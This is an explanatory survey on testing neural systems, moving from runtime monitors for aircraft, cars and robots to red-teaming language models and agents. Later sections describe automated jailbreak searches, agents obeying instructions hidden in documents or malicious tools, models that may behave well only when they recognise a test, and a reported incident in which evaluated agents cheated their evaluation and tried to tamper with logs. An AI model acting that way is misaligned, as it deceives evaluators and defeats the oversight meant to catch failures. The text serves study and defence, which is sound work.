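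Chakraborty and colleagues built a monitor for the taxiing task. They computed the states from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, under three times of day and two kinds of cloud, and labelled the images seen from those states as failures. A classifier trained on these images triggers a fallback controller when it recognises a failure image. Because the labels depend on what happens to the aircraft rather than on the size of the network's error, the classifier can ignore harmless errors. They report that it worked better than monitors based on prediction error or uncertainty. They also retrained the network on the same failures, but warn that retraining can introduce new ones, so engineers need to repeat the process.

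*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a supervisor to an existing driving planner without retraining it. A separate detector looks for objects that the planner may have missed, and a set of rules rejects unsafe paths. If the planner offers no acceptable path, a model that handles images and text selects another manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, and the rules check that too. On the routes of *Fail2Drive*, the results for the planner SparseDriveV2 were:

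| Added to the planner | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rules that reject unsafe paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Rules and the separate detector | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Rules, detector and recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The rules alone prevented most collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because the car still needed a good path after rejecting a bad one. Simpler supervisors also reduced the number of successful routes. In a separate comparison on 160 routes, one that slowed the car when the planner seemed uncertain lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%.

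Much of the improvement may come from better perception. The separate detector belongs to another planner, BridgeDrive, which also uses lidar and succeeded on 85.0% of routes without any supervisor. SparseDriveV2 with all the additions did slightly worse than that. Supervision also raised BridgeDrive's success rate, to 90.3%. Recovery decisions still take seconds, which is a long time for a car travelling at 15 m/s.

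### Alarms and the time left to act

A monitor has to give its warning while there is still time to prevent the failure. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failures of a robot controlled by a network that turns images and instructions into movements. Only 14 of the failed runs reached a saved state that counted as recoverable if the network carried on, but the number rose to 33 with a scripted recovery manoeuvre. The last chance for that manoeuvre typically came at step 64 of 220. Alarms often came later, so a monitor could detect all 66 failures and still prevent few of them.

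The time available to respond can be very short. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a monitor switches a walking robot to a balancing program when it predicts a fall. This reduced the number of falls, but under the hardest pushes a high-confidence warning came on average only 0.58 s before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time to soften the fall, even if it is not enough to prevent it.

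*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports better results for a slower task, packing reels with a real robot. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. No false alarm triggered a recovery. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials.

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. *ReAP* (2026) tested its monitor on three real robot tasks and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 on tasks where the robot failed in 25% to 50% of runs. If both shares were 90% but the system failed only once in 100 runs, then in 1,000 runs the monitor would detect nine of the ten failures and raise 99 false alarms. If each alarm stopped a vehicle in traffic, the monitor might create more danger than it removed.

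A monitor can also fail together with the network it watches, for example when sun glare hides an obstacle from the camera that both use. For this reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. A monitor that recognises ordinary failures may also not recognise those an attacker causes deliberately. Dreossi and colleagues cite work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

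### Which counterexamples help with a repair

A counterexample is most useful when it belongs to a class of conditions that an engineer can describe. For example, if the network fails when the aircraft's shadow is in the picture, that suggests which images to add and how to test the repair. A pixel pattern computed for one set of weights is much less useful, because it may stop causing errors after retraining even if the network still handles shadows and intersections the same way.

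Dreossi and colleagues looked for such classes by listing the features of each counterexample in an "error table". Among 500 counterexamples, one combination appeared 13 times: a forest road with one white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera. This doesn't show that the combination causes errors, since it might be just as common among images the detector got right. Fremont and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting successful runs as well as failures, and then switched off the shadows to confirm that they were the cause.

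Even an uncertain description can make the search more efficient. When Dreossi and colleagues concentrated the search on features from the error table, 10,000 attempts produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 images chosen this way improved the detector about as much as retraining on 750 random counterexamples.

Engineers then need to test the repaired system on fresh cases, because a network may learn the particular images it received without learning to handle the condition. Some of these cases should come from the same class. For TaxiNet's shadow, good ones would be a different runway or the longer shadows of a winter afternoon. Other cases should come from the whole range of use. TaxiNet's third network improved at the intersection but got worse elsewhere, which a test confined to the intersection would have missed. Engineers should also run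 a new search against the repaired system, since the old counterexamples came from a search against different weights.

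## Language models as systems under test

A language model takes text as input, whereas the systems in the earlier sections took signals, images, positions or game boards. It is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by choosing one token after another. Red teaming is the search for prompts that make a model write something harmful. When a program does the search, red teaming is a form of falsification in which the prompt is the disturbance x, the answer is f(x), and the specification forbids certain answers.

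*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this search as an optimisation problem. The tester looks for the set of prompts with the highest total severity, subject to a limit on their number, a minimum diversity, and a minimum share of threat categories in which at least one prompt succeeds. The last two conditions keep the search from collecting many variants of one attack. The method found 47 vulnerabilities in one open model, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The optimisation does not account for how likely a user is to write any of these prompts.

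### Stress testing a conversation

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, added such a term by applying adaptive stress testing to dialogue. One of the researchers, Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on the ACAS X tests. In their version, the state s is the conversation so far. The adversary, itself a language model, adds a passage a, and the model under test continues with s′. The adversary's reward is

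α U(s′) + ζ U(a, s′) + γ ln p(a | s) / (length of a).

U is the probability that a text is unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The first term scores the tested model's continuation alone. The second scores both passages together, because two harmless passages can be harmful in combination. The third, weighted by γ, rewards the adversary for text that the tested model might have written itself.

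Training starts from ordinary Reddit conversations, excluding those that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe. At each turn the adversary writes two passages, the tested model continues both, and training makes the adversary more likely to write the passage with the higher reward. Hardy and colleagues compared the trained adversary with four other sources of text over three turns against Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the average −ln p per token, so lower values mean more probable text.

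| Source of the adversary's text | Unsafe continuations | −ln p per token |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model trained on prompts from a toxicity dataset | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Hostile prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untrained copy of the tested model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

Hardy and colleagues summarise this as about five times the success rate with inputs 2.1 times as likely, but the two figures seem to use different baselines. The factor of five comes from the second row, where the text was slightly more probable than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter.

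The results also varied surprisingly little with the model under test. An adversary trained against Mistral 7B got average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 from all four models in the study, while one trained against TinyLlama got 0.06 or 0.07 from all four. These models had no safety training and tend to continue a text in the style it began in, so the scores may reflect the adversary's own text more than any weakness of a particular model.

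Two studies from 2026 instead test finished commercial assistants, and they use a prompt's probability only as a filter or not at all. Both are described below under model judges and adaptive search.

### How likely is a prompt?

The table gives probabilities per token, and these multiply over a passage. ASTPrompter's text scores 0.6 worse than the untrained model's, which makes each token about 1.8 times less probable. Over 20 tokens, the passage becomes about 160,000 times less probable, so text that looks nearly as natural as the model's own can still be very rare.

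More importantly, p(a | s) is the probability that the model would write the passage, not that a user would. In the ACAS X tests, the corresponding probabilities came from radar recordings of real aircraft. A language model learns its probabilities mostly from documents, so it may assign a low probability to a question full of typing errors even if thousands of users send similar ones every day. An attacker may also choose an improbable prompt on purpose. A company with records of real conversations could estimate how likely ordinary users are to write a passage, but those records would not cover a new product or future attacks.

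### Small changes to a text

A tester can limit how much each pixel in an image changes, but text has no equivalent measure of distance. Adding the single token "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Testers therefore often use another network, which can itself be wrong, to check whether two texts mean the same thing.

Gradients are also harder to use, because a tester can't move a word slightly in the right direction. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the gradient at a randomly chosen position in the prompt to estimate roughly how much each possible replacement token would raise the score. Their program picks a replacement at random, favouring those with high estimates, runs the model on the new prompt and then accepts or rejects the change. The third premise, that the same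 search methods work for both kinds of system, holds in this weaker form.

### Models as judges

"Harmful" is as hard to define for text as "pedestrian" is for images, so testers often use another language model as the oracle. Comparing such a model's verdicts with human judgement shows how misleading they can be. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, took their specifications from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five steps:

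1. Three people identified 56 safety claims in the system cards and decided which ones a tester could check by sending prompts. Only 29 qualified. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.
2. They matched these claims to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. Seventeen claims had a matching prompt. For nine of these, a switch from refusing to complying would contradict the claim.
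3. A program altered 97 of the prompts, for example by replacing words, paraphrasing or naming a different social group. Filters removed results that were ungrammatical, much less natural than the original or too different in meaning. This left 1,836 altered prompts.
4. Both models answered the original and altered prompts, and three classifier models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. If a model refused the original but seemed to comply with an altered version, that was a candidate failure.
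5. Three people checked whether the altered prompt was still harmful in the same way and whether the answer really complied.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The classifiers flagged 312 candidate failures, and people confirmed 19 of them (6.1%). In 159 cases, the altered prompt no longer had the original harmful intent. In the 135 cases where the intent was preserved or unclear, people judged 94 of the answers to be non-compliant.

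The classifiers didn't have to be very inaccurate to produce this result, because real failures were so rare. The two models gave 3,417 answers to altered prompts whose originals they had refused. The 293 unconfirmed flags were less than 9% of these answers, but they far outnumbered the real failures.

Selecting the apparent failures also selected for faulty tests. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% preserved the harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 flagged prompts did. Repeating the tests would not have revealed this problem. When Moshood and colleagues ran each flagged prompt four more times, the classifiers again labelled about 80% of the answers as compliant, so much of what looked like stable failure was the same test error recurring. Rendering errors can cause the same problem when a search picks out the few badly drawn scenes.

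The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims. At least one of these contradictions is debatable, because the claim described results on a question-answering benchmark for bias, while the counterexample came from a different kind of request. Agreement in the human checks of flagged cases was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody checked the answers that the classifiers labelled as refusals, so there may be more than 19 real failures.

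### Adaptive search and its failure rates

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in all three roles: a Challenger writes the test, a Target answers it and a Judge scores the answer. The loop in its full name, "Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming", is the search, in which each result influences the next test. Most falsifiers have such a loop, which is separate from a closed loop in the control engineer's sense.

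CART divides the possible failures into 12 kinds of risk. For each kind, it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, where n is the number of tests of that kind so far and f is the number of failures. It then tests the kind with the highest draw. The draw averages 0.5 for an untested kind, 0.33 for one with three failures in ten tests, and 0.08 for one with no failures in ten. The search therefore returns to known weaknesses without abandoning kinds it has hardly tested.

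One of the 12 kinds is refusing harmless requests. A language model can refuse any request, so every harmful answer is avoidable in principle, whereas no planner can avoid a pedestrian who steps out one metre ahead. Users are therefore easier than pedestrians to treat as free disturbances. But a model that refused everything would pass a test for harmful answers, so the specification also has to forbid needless refusals.

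In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Kimi K2.6 as the Target throughout, while seven models took turns as Challenger and as Judge. Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% depending on the pair. The choice of Challenger explained 74% of the variation between pairs, and the choice of Judge explained 6%. When the seven Judges scored Kimi's answers to a fixed set of prompts, without a Challenger, the rate was between 0% and 5.5%. Since Kimi was the same in every test, none of these percentages can be taken as its failure rate in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their results in general.

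### Agents and tools

Harmful text from a chatbot is a component error. Whether the text does any damage depends on the filters around the model and on what the reader does with it. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read files, send email or run commands. Its actions change what it reads next, so it operates in a closed loop, as a controller does. If an agent accepts a false instruction hidden in a web page and writes it into its notes, it may follow that instruction again several steps later.

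Rules about a model's actions are often easier to specify than rules about its text. A program can check the rule "never send the customer list to an outside address" against the email log without deciding what counts as harmful writing. Such rules still depend on context, because sending a file may be right in one task and wrong in another.

CART tests agents with imitation tools that record each call and return a fixed reply, so no real files or mailboxes are affected. Written rules flag dangerous actions, and a planted marker shows whether the agent has followed an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's reply. Zhang and colleagues found almost no failures when they replayed stored test cases unchanged, but with the adaptive search they found substantial failure rates in all seven models they tested. A model's performance on separate prompts did not reliably predict its performance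 with tools. GPT-5.5, for example, ranked worse in the agent tests than in the text-only tests.

The search focused mostly on one weakness that lets an attacker register a malicious tool for the agent to use. It did so because it kept finding failures there, so the counts show where to look first, but not which attacks are most common.

Two features of the setup limit the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate as an agent, but it also wrote all the adaptive tests, and it may be worse at finding its own weaknesses than those of other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged every model, including itself. The tools' replies are also fixed, so the loop is only partly closed. If an agent changes a setting and the tool still reports the old value, the test can't show what the change would have led to.

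### Estimating rare outputs

A model that answers billions of prompts can fail often even if failure on any one prompt is very unlikely. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating such probabilities without waiting for a failure. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as random sequences of English words. Because they drew each token independently, they knew the exact probability of every prompt. They counted it as a failure when the model gave a particular token the highest score, which is harmless in itself.

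To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution and chose tokens that received the highest score on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 prompts. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs, so random sampling would probably not find even one example.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. They sample more often from prompts that the gradient suggests will produce the token, then weight the results to correct for this. A third, called quadratic logit decomposition, needs no example of the failure. It records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network just before it scores the tokens, and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the token. With 65,536 records, there are 4.3 billion combinations.

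Suppose a failure requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each of which occurs once in 10,000 runs. Among 65,536 runs, a tester would find about six or seven of each but probably no run with both. Multiplying the two frequencies gives an estimate of about 1 in 100 million, which is right if the parts are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 1 in 10,000.

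In the experiments, both importance sampling methods did better than the decomposition, which did better than a simple bell-curve estimate. But importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure, which is sometimes practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. A tester could not feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but could easily estimate the code's probability by treating all codes as equally likely.

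Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both the estimates and their scoring. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 if it is ten times too high, but infinite if it is zero. They avoided infinite scores by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a tester of a real system wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu replace the score with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

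The paper also proposes a new method that works like subset simulation but searches over activations instead of prompts. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method needs a model of which activations are normal, and an error in that model affects the result in the same way as a wrong p.

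All of this concerns single tokens from very small models. A company could simply block a single dangerous token, but Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about involve long texts or actions in the outside world.

### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and forecast what would happen with many more prompts than they had tested. Language models usually sample tokens according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. For each prompt, Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities can show which prompts came closest to producing the behaviour, even if it never appeared in the test.

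Jones and colleagues assume that −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases linearly with ln n when n is large, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. If the worst 1 in 100 prompts reach 10^(−6) and the worst 1 in 1,000 reach 10^(−4), the exponent has shrunk by a third. Under the assumption, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n, so the worst 1 in 10,000 would reach about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst 1 in 100,000 about 1.7%. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

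Tests of this method used Claude models from 2024 and prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

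In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence or keyword, because a tester can calculate its probability without generating thousands of answers. This measure misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword gave similarly useful forecasts.

Even if no single prompt is very dangerous, the total risk can be high. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

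The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the prompts in actual use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues generated both with a language model, so this was true by construction. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary users. The assumption would still be false for attackers who study the model and change their approach.

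### When a system can recognise a test

All these estimates also depend on the system behaving the same when tested as when used. Control engineers seldom need to state this premise, because a simple braking controller given the same speed and distance calculates the same command in a simulator and on a road. There have been exceptions, such as Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. But people had to program that behaviour deliberately.

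A language model could pick up such behaviour in training, without anyone intending it, because a prompt can contain clues that it is a test, such as a story that is too neat or a tool that gives the same reply every time. Suppose a model fails in 1% of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it recognises 95% of the tests, the tester measures a failure rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. A search guided by failures would also get most of its information from the few tests that the model didn't recognise.

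Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme version, in which a model looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. They suggest defining an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic action under it. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. In principle, a method based on activations could detect the danger without anyone finding the input that triggers it, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

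More realistic tests would remove some clues that a system is being tested, but they wouldn't help if the system interferes with the scoring. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on their evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs.

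One incident can't show how often agents do this, but it undermines falsification's assumption that a system can affect the tester's score only through what it does during the run. The braking car can change the measured gap only by braking. An agent that can reach the scorer or its logs can change the score without changing its other behaviour, which would misdirect a search guided by that score. Testers therefore need to keep the scorer and its records out of such agents' reach.
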